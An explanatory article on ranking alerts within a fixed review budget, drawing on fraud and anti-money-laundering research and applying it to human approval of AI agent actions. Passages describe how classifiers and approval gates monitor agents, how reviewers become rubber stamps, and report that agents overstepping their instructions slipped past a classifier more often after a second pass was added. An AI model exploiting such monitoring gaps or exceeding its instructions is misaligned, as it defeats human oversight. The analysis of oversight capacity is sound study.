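# Ranking alerts within a fixed review capacity instead of using fixed score cutoffs

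## Alerts, scores, cutoffs and review capacity

An alert is an item that a system marks for possible human review. Alert triage means deciding which alerts to review when there are more than people can check. Banks do this with card payments, and social media companies do it with posts. Software teams have started doing it with the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands. A team with too many alerts can either set a fixed level of risk and review every alert at or above it, however long that takes, or fix the amount of review time, rank the alerts by risk and review from the top until the time runs out.

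### From score to outcome

A card payment passes several automatic checks before anyone looks at it. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the spending limit within milliseconds. Hand-written rules then deny payments that look plainly fraudulent, such as an internet purchase through an unsecured website. After the bank authorises the remaining payments, more hand-written rules and a statistical model compare each one with the cardholder's earlier payments and give it a numerical risk score.

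A payment with a high enough score becomes an alert, which sits in a case-management tool until an investigator phones the cardholder. If the payment was fraudulent, the investigator usually checks the card's other recent payments too, and the card stays blocked. Either way, the investigator labels the payment "genuine" or "fraudulent", and engineers use those labels to train later versions of the model. Because the bank authorised the payment before it was scored, the main benefit of a quick review is preventing the next fraud on the same card.

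An agent's proposed action takes a similar path, except that it has not happened yet. An approval gate holds the action until a person or a rule allows it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a simple version in which each action gets a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run, and the rest wait for a person.

Working products do more automatic filtering before involving a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the filtering in Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because version control keeps a record of them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that makes a fast yes-or-no check and then, only if that check flags the action, a slower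 one with reasoning. If an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The user hears about it after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is attached, the program stops instead. Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, so users on those plans now see only some of the actions the system flags.

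While a card alert waits for review, a thief may still be able to use the card. An agent's action does no harm while it waits for review, but the delay holds up the agent's work.

### False alarms, misses and the size of the queue

A score needs only to put items in order, but it is more useful when it is a calibrated probability. Of the items that a calibrated model scores near 0.8, about 80% are positive, as *Probability calibration*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains. A team can therefore add up calibrated scores to get the expected number of frauds in its queue. The 0-to-100 scores in Turan's gate, which come from rules and a language model, are not calibrated, so they can only be used to rank items.

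Traditionally, every item that scores above a fixed cutoff goes to review, however many there are. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes this as the usual practice of banks and card networks, and adds that the growing number of cases can quickly exhaust the staff who investigate them.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* has a toy example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. The frauds score 0.9 and 0.35. Two genuine payments score 0.45 and 0.4, and the others 0.2 or less. A cutoff of 0.5 produces one alert, for the first fraud. The second fraud gets no alert, which makes it a miss. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 quadruples the workload to four alerts, which catch both frauds but include two false alarms, harmless items sent for review. Precision, the share of alerts that are really harmful, falls from 100% to 50%. Recall, the share of harmful items that become alerts, rises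 from 50% to 100%.

The trade-off is harsher in practice because harmful items are so rare. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used data from the payment company Worldline in which about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when nearly all of an agent's actions are benign, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. When Anthropic tested 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, the fast pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, or about 850, while the two passes together wrongly flagged 0.4%, or about 40. But on a separate set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second pass raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. That set held only 52 actions, so the exact rates are uncertain,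 though an increase is to be expected.

Review capacity is the number of reviews, or of reviewer minutes, available in a period. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations running agents record it as a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. The Worldline system had a capacity of 100 alerts a day, which Carcillo and colleagues attribute to cost and the organisation of work. This limit does not depend on the amount of fraud. A fixed capacity leads to top-k ranking, which orders the day's items by score and sends only the first k, here 100, to review.

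*Precision top-k metrics*, another chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, applies this rule to a week of simulated payments. The table gives the counts. False alarms and misses are calculated by subtraction, assuming investigators recognise every fraud they review.

| Day | Reviewed | Frauds that day | Frauds caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 26 | 74 | 29 |
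| 2 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 56 | 26 | 74 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 56 | 33 | 67 | 23 |
| 5 | 100 | 59 | 30 | 70 | 29 |
| 6 | 100 | 58 | 35 | 65 | 23 |
| 7 | 100 | 41 | 19 | 81 | 22 |

Precision ranges from 19% to 35% and recall from 46% to 60%. The model is deliberately crude (a decision tree two levels deep), so these figures matter less than the pattern, in which the second column stays constant while the last one varies. The number of frauds also limits precision. With 55 frauds and 100 reviews on the first day, even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of only 55%.

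The last column relies on the true label of every payment, which the simulation provides but a real team lacks. A real team knows its false alarms once it has made the phone calls, but it can't count its misses that way because nobody has checked those payments.

### What a surge changes

Suppose a team can review 100 alerts a day and its cutoff normally produces 90. Then a batch of stolen card numbers pushes the figure to 150 for five days. (The numbers are invented.) *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that must review AI-generated submissions, writes the backlog as

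$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\; Q_t + A_t - K)$$

where, for this example, $Q_t$ is the number of alerts already waiting on day $t$, $A_t$ the number that arrive and $K$ the capacity. Each day of the surge adds 50, so after five days 250 alerts are waiting. When arrivals go back to 90 the team has ten reviews a day to spare, and it needs another 25 days to clear the pile. If reviewers work in order of arrival, an alert that joins at the peak waits two and a half days. Where alerts carry deadlines, some will reach theirs before anyone opens them, which is called expiry.

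If the same team instead has a fixed capacity of 100 reviews a day, the surge creates no backlog, but the team never opens the 50 lowest-scored alerts from each surge day, 250 in total. On each of the 25 quieter days that follow, the ten spare reviews go to items that the old cutoff would have excluded. Both policies use 3,000 reviews over the thirty days, but they differ in which items the team reviews and when.

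A fixed cutoff applies the same standard of risk every day, so the workload varies and reviews are usually delayed when it exceeds capacity. A fixed review budget keeps the workload constant, but the amount of unreviewed risk varies. During a surge, the riskiest alert left out of the budget is riskier than on an ordinary day, so one more review is worth more. Letting alerts expire under a fixed cutoff is arguably the worst outcome, at least when reviewers take alerts in order of arrival, because some alerts still go unreviewed and which ones depends on timing rather than score.

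Delay sets in well before arrivals exceed capacity, because alerts come in bunches. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, simulated Facebook's review of posts and tried moving one queue to reviewers at a site in Texas. Reviewer time stayed at 1,660 hours while the work rose about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, which took utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a post's arrival in the queue to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, applies standard queueing theory to agents' requests for approval and gets the same behaviour, with an expected wait that grows without limit once arrivals match capacity. It also sets a deadline, the period within which the action can still be reversed, and treats the action as denied if no operator can reach it in that time.

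An alert budget keeps the workload constant only if it is set as a number of reviews or minutes. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) uses a percentage instead, testing its models on the highest-scoring 0.1% to 5% of transactions and calling this the alert budget. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but if the number of payments doubles, so does the number of reviews.

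Organisations that use agents often cause their own surges in alerts. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) applies the same backlog equation to the requests that coding agents send to human staff, and treats the expected number of new requests as proportional to the work the agents complete. Unlike a fraud team, which doesn't control how many people attempt fraud, a software team that doubles its agents' output roughly doubles its own alerts. If it hires nobody, it is also choosing either to accept a backlog or to leave a larger share of alerts unreviewed.

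### Order, number and overflow

People arguing about cutoffs and budgets are often debating three decisions at once: the order in which reviewers take alerts, how many they review, and what happens to the rest. A team that prioritises by risk has decided only the order. If it has time to review every alert, the order affects only which alerts wait longest.

Ranking alerts, setting score cutoffs and setting review capacity are separate decisions. Makhijani and colleagues use their simulator separately for the formula that ranks posts within a queue, the score thresholds that put posts into it, and the number of reviewers assigned to it. *Flow-by-Flow* caps total review time, but reviewers take submissions in order of entry rather than by risk. A fixed cutoff can also be combined with ranking, with reviewers working through the queue from the highest score down.

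Teams can easily neglect to decide how many alerts people will review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, gives a rule that an agent must ask a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above a spending limit. None of these conditions depends on how many requests are already waiting, so the number of reviews depends on how many requests the agents generate. Review capacity, k, need not be fixed. In *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of its manual for examiners, the US bank supervisors' joint council (FFIEC) expects a bank to assign adequate staff for its risk profile and transaction volume. On that view, capacity should follow the risk, and a shortage of reviewers does not justify a backlog.

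An overflow rule determines what happens to items that exceed review capacity. The four options are to make the items wait, refuse them, let them through, or slow the source that produces them. If a team doesn't choose a rule, the system's design sets a default. For card payments, the default is to let items through, because authorisation comes before scoring. For an agent behind a plain approval gate, the default is to wait, because the action stays on hold until somebody answers.

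Turan compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to its human reviewer and one that sends five hundred. He doesn't think the second is safer, although he supposes most people would. By the three-hundredth routine request, he argues, the reviewer is just clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day and approve 97% of them. The approval rate could be that high because most of the commands are harmless or because users have stopped reading the prompts. If they have stopped reading, limiting the number of requests could make each review more useful. But under the same limit, people would examine a smaller share of actions as the number of agents grows, and nobody would have to approve that change. It is an open question whether limiting the review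 of agent actions by capacity is sound risk management or a way of lowering scrutiny without deciding to.

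## Spending a fixed review budget on the highest-ranked alerts

If a team knows how valuable each review is, and all reviews take about the same time, it should sort the alerts by value and review them in order until it reaches its daily capacity. Measuring how good such a list is, or handling alerts that people must review or skip as soon as they arrive, is harder.

### Why sorting is optimal

Suppose $n$ alerts are waiting and the team can review $k$ of them. The value of a review, $v_i$ for alert $i$, is the expected loss that reviewing the alert prevents, compared with the best decision the team could make without a review. (Estimating this value is a problem of its own. Assume for now that the team has solved it.) If $x_i$ is 1 for an alert the team reviews and 0 for an alert it skips, the problem is

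$$\max_{x}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \le k, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

A team that can review $k$ alerts gets the highest total value by reviewing the $k$ alerts with the highest values. If it skips one of these and reviews an alert from further down the list, swapping the two uses the same number of reviews and cannot reduce the total value. Repeated swaps turn any selection of $k$ alerts into the first $k$ on the list, so no other selection has a higher total.

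Sorting is still optimal when nobody knows the capacity in advance. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A New Perspective on Classification*, treat capacity as a random number $W$. The alert in place $i$ gets a review only if capacity turns out to be at least $i$, which has probability $w_i = P(W \ge i)$. This probability can only fall further down the list. If alert $i$ stands above alert $j$ and is worth at least as much, then

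$$(w_i v_i + w_j v_j) - (w_i v_j + w_j v_i) = (w_i - w_j)(v_i - v_j) \ge 0$$

so exchanging their places never helps. A team can sort its alerts in the morning without knowing how many reviewers will turn up. If it used a cutoff instead, it would have to guess.

With a known capacity, though, ranking and a cutoff come to the same thing. Let $\lambda$ be the value of the best alert left unreviewed, which is the one in place $k+1$. For any selection within capacity,

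$$\sum_i v_i x_i = \sum_i (v_i - \lambda)x_i + \lambda \sum_i x_i \;\le\; \sum_i \max(v_i - \lambda, 0) + \lambda k$$

The first $k$ alerts reach this upper limit exactly, because each of them is worth at least $\lambda$ and every other alert is worth at most $\lambda$. The team could therefore get the same result by reviewing every alert worth more than $\lambda$ and filling any remaining places with alerts worth exactly $\lambda$. Economists call $\lambda$, the value of one more review, the shadow price of capacity. Unlike a fixed cutoff, it depends on the day's alerts, so the team can't choose it in advance.

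The argument assumes that all reviews take the same time. An alert worth $500 that takes 50 minutes returns $10 a minute, while an alert worth $120 that takes six minutes returns $20 a minute, so a team short of time should rank by value per minute. This rule can fall short of the optimum when the next review on the list doesn't fit into the time left, but the team loses at most that review's value.

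The value of reviewing several alerts also has to equal the sum of their individual values. Investigators usually check a card's other recent payments when they review an alert, so a second alert on the same card then adds almost nothing. A ranked list of payments can therefore waste places near the top on repeat alerts, and ranking cards instead of payments avoids this.

### A day with three bands of alerts

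Consider a team that makes 120 reviews a day at a cost of $20 each. Its alerts fall into three bands by value. (The figures are invented.)

| Band | Value of each review | Alerts, ordinary day | Reviewed | Alerts, doubled day | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| B | $120 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| C | $30 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

On an ordinary day, bands A and B fill the team's capacity exactly. The reviews cost $2,400 and prevent $29,600 of expected loss. The highest-ranked remaining alert is in band C, so one more review is worth $30.

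If the number of alerts in every band doubles and the reviewers work at the same pace, the team reviews all 80 A alerts and 40 of the B alerts. The 120 unreviewed B alerts represent $14,400 of preventable expected loss, on top of the $12,000 in band C. One more review is now worth $120, four times as much as the day before.

The team prevents more loss on the doubled day, $44,800, because it reviews better alerts. But that is only 63% of what it could have prevented with unlimited capacity, compared with 83% on the ordinary day. A manager who looked only at losses prevented would mistake the surge for an improvement.

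If the team instead reviews every alert worth at least $100, it selects the same 120 alerts on an ordinary day but 240 on a doubled day, so each doubled day adds 120 to the backlog. After five doubled days, 600 alerts are waiting. The backlog never shrinks, because even an ordinary day brings 120 new alerts, which take up the team's full capacity. If reviewers take alerts in order of arrival, each alert from then on waits five days, including those worth $500. If they take the most valuable first, they do the same reviews as under the budget, and the backlog consists of 600 B alerts that they never review.

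### When capacity is too small

This team is too small even on an ordinary day. One more review costs $20 and prevents $30 of expected loss. Another 200 reviews would clear band C, costing $4,000 and preventing $6,000 of expected loss. In expected-value terms, capacity is too small whenever one more review is worth more than it costs. The team should not add reviews that are worth less than they cost, or make them just because it has capacity left.

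The comparison has to use the value of the next review, not the average review. The average review on the ordinary day prevents about $247 in losses, which makes the team look like excellent value for money, but that average would be the same if every alert in band C were worth a dollar.

A review cost that is the same for every alert doesn't affect the ranking. For example, subtracting $20 from every value leaves the order unchanged. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* makes the same point, that a flat cost per review sets the budget but doesn't change the order.

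Companies usually can't hire reviewers for a single day, so the value of adding permanent staff should be averaged over the days they will work. Suppose that each review costs $50 and every tenth day is a doubled day. One more review a day is worth $30 on nine days and $120 on the tenth, or $39 on average, so another permanent reviewer would cost more than the extra reviews are worth. Overtime on the doubled day is still worthwhile if it costs less than $120 a review.

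The test is only as reliable as its inputs, and under it a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A company that could not survive the $1 million loss would want more review capacity than the test indicates.

### Measuring the top of the list

A team that reviews k items needs to know how many harmful items are among them. If the first $k$ items include $h_k$ harmful ones, out of $H$ that day, then

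$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{h_k}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{h_k}{H}$$

These are ordinary precision and recall, with the first k items as the alerts. On a given day and at a given k, both measures rank competing models in the same order, because only $h_k$ differs between the models. But they can rank days differently. If fraud doubles and the model keeps working as before, precision usually rises, because there is more fraud to put at the top, while recall may well fall.

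When there are fewer reviews ($k$) than harmful items ($H$), recall cannot exceed $k/H$, just as precision cannot exceed $H/k$ when there are fewer harmful items than reviews. *TRACK* (2026) proposes a model for finding money-laundering accounts and compares it with the best rival on several datasets. On one of them, AMLSim, both models have a recall of 23.6% at 100 alerts, but at 500 alerts the new model reaches 99.8% and the best rival 82.3%. The data probably contain about 424 laundering accounts, in which case 100 reviews could find at most 23.6% of them and both models' first 100 alerts were all correct. A test at only 100 alerts would have missed the difference between the models.

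Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, designed their measures around what investigators can check. Like Carcillo and colleagues, they used Worldline data, assumed a capacity of 100 cards a day, and reported results for both payments and cards. Their alert precision is precision at k for payments. But they prefer card precision, the share of the k checked cards that are fraudulent, because investigators check a whole card at a time. Card precision counts several fraudulent payments on one card as one success.

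To account for the ceiling, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues divide card precision by the highest value it could have reached that day. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find 40 fraudulent ones, on a day when 50 cards were fraudulent. Card precision is 0.4 and the highest possible value is 0.5, so normalised card precision is 0.8. This is the same as recall whenever there are fewer fraudulent cards than checks. A team can calculate plain card precision as soon as investigators finish their phone calls, but it can calculate the normalised version only after cardholders have reported the frauds that investigators missed. The researchers therefore recommend the normalised version for testing on past data.

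The choice of measure also affects whether results appear to justify hiring. In one test by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, normalised card precision rose from 0.40 with 100 checks a day to 0.48 with 300. They attribute the gain to the model learning from the extra labels, and suggest that companies could use the result when deciding whether to hire investigators. The extra labels probably do help. But on any day with fewer than 300 fraudulent cards, the measure at 300 checks is the same as recall, which rises with the number of checks even if the model learns nothing. The staffing test avoids this problem by measuring what the additional reviews prevent.

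### Why scores for the whole ranking mislead

Researchers often judge models by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud ranks above a randomly chosen genuine payment. ROC-AUC measures ranking across the whole list, but reviewers check only the small fraction at the top.

Suppose a team can review 100 of 100,000 payments, and 200 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. One model ranks 1,000 genuine payments first and all 200 frauds immediately after them. Its ROC-AUC is 0.99, because every fraud ranks above 99% of the genuine payments, but the team finds no fraud. Another model ranks 100 frauds first and scatters the other 100 at random. Its ROC-AUC is 0.75, but all 100 payments the team reviews are fraudulent. This example is extreme, but milder versions are common when harm is rare. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026),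 where about one transaction in a thousand is laundering, calls ROC-AUC unreliable at that rate for the same reason. It reports, among other measures, the recall within the highest-scoring few percent of transactions.

Real models can show the same reversal. Using the 2014–2015 part of their data, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared a model that learned only from investigators' recent findings with an idealised one that learned from the true label of every recent payment. The model trained on investigators' findings had a much lower ROC-AUC (0.87 against 0.96), but 73% of its alerts were frauds, compared with 63% for the idealised model. They explain that investigators' findings cover only payments that already looked risky, so a model that learns from them gets better at telling frauds from legitimate payments that look similar. The idealised model learned mostly from ordinary payments and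 became good at ranking payments that investigators would never review. Averaging the model trained on investigators' findings with one that learned from older but complete labels gave the best precision, 77%.

Average precision is a better summary than ROC-AUC when harm is rare. It averages the precision at each place in the list where a harmful item appears, so it depends more on the top of the list. But it can still favour the wrong model when review capacity is limited. Vanderschueren and colleagues trained models on 14 datasets from fraud detection, credit scoring, marketing and customer retention. They compared an ordinary classifier, trained to predict the probability of each outcome, with a ranking model trained to order items correctly in the part of the list that reviewers were likely to reach. The classifier had the higher average precision, 0.942 against 0.937. But under an uncertain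 capacity centred on about 100 items, the ranking model had the higher expected precision, 0.66 against 0.50.

That gap looks too large. An average precision of 0.94 should be hard to reconcile with a precision of 0.50 near the top of the list, unless the calculation also gives credit for recognising harmless items, and the paper does not explain this. Results also varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of more than 0.25 for both models. The direction of the result is plausible, since training a model to rank items nobody will review can make it worse at ranking the rest, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

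A model may also rank one kind of thing well and another poorly. Hong, Lim and Kim (2026), in *DOiT*, studied money-laundering reviews that use two models. The first chooses accounts for analysts to open. The second learns from the network of transfers between accounts and traces where the money went. It also scores each account, and these scores can be used to reorder the queue. On AMLWorld, a synthetic dataset, the second model was better at ranking suspicious transfers, but reordering a good queue by its account scores left analysts with fewer laundering accounts among the same number of reviews. The same scores improved a queue that was poor to begin with.

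When capacity is fixed, every account that enters the first k pushes another out, so the change in the number of laundering accounts there equals the number that enter minus the number that leave. Displacing accounts tends to lose more laundering accounts near the top of a good queue, where most of them are, than further down. The better of two orders can therefore depend on k. Hong and colleagues tested every capacity from 100 accounts up to the full pool because staffing, not the model, determines capacity.

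Precision and recall at k can also fail to reveal a problem that arises before ranking. In the AMLWorld test, monitoring rules first narrowed 141,389 accounts to 6,057 candidates, which included only 448 of the 1,213 laundering accounts. Analysts who review only these candidates can find at most 37% of the laundering accounts, however well a model ranks them. A team that calculates recall within its own pool of alerts will miss this limit, because the calculation leaves out the other 765 laundering accounts.

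Researchers also don't always know which items are harmful. *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) uses a cryptocurrency dataset in which about 66% of the account holders in the test period have no label. If the first 100 on a list consist of 20 known criminals, 15 people known to be innocent and 65 unknowns, precision at 100 could be anything from 20% to 85%. The paper recommends reporting the three counts separately.

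Precision and recall both count items, so a missed $5 fraud lowers recall as much as a missed $5,000 one. When *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* multiplied fraud scores by the payment amount before ranking, average precision on a set of real online payments fell from 0.548 to 0.307, but the share of fraudulent dollars within the top 1% of payments rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. Since the objective in this section is to maximise total value, a team that knows the value of each item should report the value captured in the first k reviews and treat precision and recall as supporting figures.

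A fixed review budget doesn't help if the scores are bad. *CT0* (2026) tested a language model for cybersecurity on about 1.6 million alerts, grouped into 47,064 records, with enough capacity to review roughly a quarter of the records each hour. The model's ranking kept 6.0% of the records that belonged to real attacks, far below the roughly 25% that random selection would have kept. Ranking the records by alert count alone kept 42.4%. The paper attributes the model's poor result to its input, which included little more than the type of each alert and a rough count. Such a failure is easy to overlook with a fixed budget because the workload stays as planned.

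### Alerts that cannot wait

A team can sort a full day's alerts only after all of them have arrived. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues admit that treating a day's alerts as a single batch is a simplification, because real systems raise alerts while payments are coming in. If alerts can wait a few hours, a team can sort them in batches and lose little. If reviewers must take or pass each alert immediately, they have to estimate how it would rank against alerts they have not seen yet.

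Suppose a team has one review left and two more alerts will arrive, each with a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The team must decide whether to review the first alert before it sees the second. If it passes on the first, it will review the second, which is worth 50 on average, so it should review the first only if that alert is worth more than 50. This happens half the time, and the first alert is then worth 75 on average. The other half of the time, the team gets 50 on average from the second alert. The expected value is therefore 62.5, compared with 50 for a team that always reviews the first alert. A team that could see both values before choosing would average 66.7, about 4 more.

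The same reasoning applies with three alerts to come and one review left. Passing the first alert leaves the two-alert problem, which is worth 62.5, so that is the first alert's cutoff. The cutoff drops to 50 for the second alert and to zero for the third, since an unused review is worthless at the end. If the team starts with two reviews instead, the first cutoff is lower. Keeping both for the last two alerts would bring in 100 on average, while using one now leaves 62.5 to come, so the first alert needs to be worth only 37.5. In every case the cutoff is the value of having one more review for the rest of the day. It plays the same role as $\lambda$ did for the sorted list, except that the team now has to forecast it.

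Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1972), in *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem*, solved a more general version. Workers with different probabilities of success wait for jobs of random value. Each worker can do only one job, and the reward is the worker's probability of success times the job's value. The best policy divides the range of possible values into intervals and gives a job to the least reliable worker if its value falls in the lowest interval, to the next least reliable if it falls in the second, and so on. The intervals depend on how many jobs are left and how their values are distributed, but not on the workers' probabilities.

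A review budget is the special case in which some workers always succeed, representing reviews, and the rest never succeed, representing skipped alerts. Only one boundary between intervals then matters, and it serves as the cutoff. In the three-alert example, the cutoff is 37.5 for a team with two reviews and 62.5 for a team with one.

In 1974 Albright extended the problem to jobs that arrive at random times, so that nobody knows how many are still to come. Dervovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times*, adapted his solution to fraud alerts. The team has a fixed number of reviews to use before time $T$. For each number of reviews left, $k$, there is a separate cutoff that changes through the day, $y_k(t)$. If alerts arrive at rate $a(t)$ and have random value $X$, the cutoffs satisfy

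$$\frac{dy_k}{dt} = -a(t)\,\big[\phi(y_k) - \phi(y_{k-1})\big], \qquad y_k(T) = 0, \qquad \phi(y) = E\big[\max(X - y, 0)\big]$$

where $\phi(y_0)$ counts as zero. The function $\phi$ gives the average amount by which an arriving alert beats the cutoff, counting alerts below it as zero. For a team with one review left, the equation makes the cutoff fall at a speed equal to the arrival rate times this average. The more often good alerts come along, the more the team gives up with each hour that passes. Adding up the starting cutoffs for 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the full number of reviews gives the total value the team can expect that day.

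Albright assumed that the team knows the arrival rate and the distribution of values. Dervovic and colleagues estimate both from past days. They count the alerts that arrived in each part of the day, calculate $\phi$ from the observed values, and solve the equations numerically. They prove that with enough past days, the expected result gets arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The fraud tests used two public datasets and valued each payment at its fraud probability times its amount. On the dataset with 69 test days, with 15 or more reviews a day, the method captured more fraudulent money than any rival except one that was given the true fraud labels. It even beat "hindsight", a rival that waited until the end of the day before choosing. Hindsight took the largest payments that the classifier had marked as fraud, ignoring how likely each one was to be fraudulent. On the other dataset,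 which had only one test day, the method overtook hindsight at 60 reviews. On both datasets it caught fewer frauds than its rivals because it saved its reviews for expensive ones.

The cutoffs depend on tomorrow's alerts resembling past ones. In simulations with 20 reviews, a tenfold error in the average value of an alert reduced the attainable result by about 80%. A tenfold error in the arrival rate reduced it by up to 60%, a loss the researchers call relatively small. Smaller errors reduced it much less. The method also assumes that a review takes no time and that the value of one alert carries no information about the next. A batch of stolen card numbers breaks the second assumption, since one valuable alert is then a sign of more to come. Cutoffs based on ordinary days would be too low at the start of such a surge, and the team would use its reviews on alerts worth less than the ones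 about to arrive. The researchers leave the case of an opponent who adapts to the cutoffs for future work.

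## Ranking by the loss a review is expected to prevent

A risk score estimates only the chance that an item is harmful. To work out the value of reviewing it, the team also has to estimate how much damage the item would do, how likely a reviewer is to stop it, and what the system would do with it if nobody reviewed it.

### Building the value of a review

Take an alert that will go through unless a reviewer stops it. Let $p$ be the probability that the item is harmful and $L$ the loss if a harmful item goes through, so the expected loss without a review is $pL$. If reviewers stop a harmful item with probability $q$, a review prevents $pqL$ on average. But reviewers sometimes refuse harmless items too. Let $f$ be the probability of that mistake, $B$ its cost, and $D$ the cost of holding the item while it waits. The value of the review is then

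$$v = pqL - (1-p)fB - D$$

Suppose a $2,000 bank transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Reviewers stop 80% of fraudulent transfers and refuse 5% of genuine ones. Each wrong refusal costs $100 in lost business, and the delay from each review costs $5. Reviewing the transfer prevents $160 of expected fraud and does $9.50 of expected harm, so the review is worth $150.50. If the chance of fraud were 0.1%, the review would be worth −$8.40, and the team should let the transfer through even if a reviewer were available. (All the dollar examples in this section are invented.)

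The loss $L$ is what a review can still prevent, which may differ from the amount on the alert. When a bank has already authorised a card payment, $L$ is mostly what the thief could still take from the card. For social media posts, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) multiplies the harm per period by the number of periods in which people will see the post. A post that has already reached most of its audience is therefore hardly worth reviewing, however harmful it was.

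The chance of prevention, $q$, also varies between alerts. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) treats human effort as a budget to spread over cases, and notes that allocating it requires estimates of the algorithm's and the human's error rates on each case. If reviewers are wrong about a difficult case as often as the algorithm is, having them review it gains nothing.

If every missed item costs the same and reviewers are equally good at all of them, the team can ignore most of this and rank by probability. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the algebra. Charge $c$ for each harmless item reviewed and $1-c$ for each harmful item missed. With $K$ reviews, $P$ harmful items and $T$ of them found, the total cost is

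$$c(K-T) + (1-c)(P-T) = cK + (1-c)P - T$$

Only $T$ depends on the ranking, so the ranking that finds the largest number of harmful items minimizes the total loss. Ranking by expected loss gives a different order only when losses, or the chances of preventing them, differ between alerts.

### Value per minute

Suppose alert X has a probability of 0.9 and a loss of $50, and alert Y has a probability of 0.05 and a loss of $10,000. Assume that a review always prevents the whole loss and does no harm. A team that ranks by probability reviews X first, while a team that ranks by expected loss reviews Y first, because Y's expected loss is $500 and X's is $45. But if X takes 5 minutes to review and Y takes 60, reviewing X prevents $9 of expected loss per minute and reviewing Y prevents $8.33, so a team short of time should start with X.

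Ranking by value per minute is a greedy rule, meaning it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead. It would be optimal if part of a review delivered a proportional part of its value, but half a fraud investigation usually prevents nothing. If only X and Y are waiting, a reviewer with 60 minutes left who follows the rule starts with X, has only 55 minutes left, which is too little for Y, and prevents $45 of loss instead of $500. If twelve alerts like X were waiting, the rule would give the best result, because reviewing them would fill the hour and prevent $540.

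Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. A simple safeguard is to take either the greedy selection or the single most valuable alert that fits, whichever is worth more. The result is always worth at least half of the best possible total, because the greedy selection and the first alert that did not fit are together worth at least as much as that total.

Vanderschueren and colleagues leave it to future work to handle tasks that need different amounts of effort. They give the example of large loans, which take more resources. If valuable alerts generally take longer to review, ranking by value alone favours them too much.

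### Why the riskiest alert may not need a reviewer

The formula above assumes that an item goes through if nobody reviews it. Many systems can also block items automatically, and then the team should compare a review with the better of the two automatic decisions. Letting the item through has an expected loss of $pL$, and blocking it has an expected loss of $(1-p)B$. The value of a review becomes

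$$v = \min\big(pL,\; (1-p)B\big) - \big[\,p(1-q)L + (1-p)fB + D\,\big]$$

where the square bracket is the expected loss with a review. For the $2,000 transfer, letting it through costs $200 on average, but blocking it costs only $90. With a review, the expected loss is $49.50. The review is therefore worth $40.50, not $150.50.

If reviews were instant and never wrong, the bracket would be zero and the value would be the smaller of the two automatic losses. Decision theorists call that amount the expected value of perfect information. The table shows it for a $1,000 payment when a wrongful block costs $50.

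| Probability of fraud | Expected loss if allowed | Expected loss if blocked | Value of a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5.00 | $49.75 | $5.00 |
| 1% | $10.00 | $49.50 | $10.00 |
| 4.8% | $48.00 | $47.60 | $47.60 |
| 20% | $200.00 | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| 90% | $900.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Reviewing the payment with a 90% chance of fraud is no more valuable than reviewing the one with a 0.5% chance, because the system can block the first automatically and will usually be right. The most valuable review in the table is of the payment with a 4.8% chance of fraud, where automatically blocking and automatically approving have almost the same expected loss.

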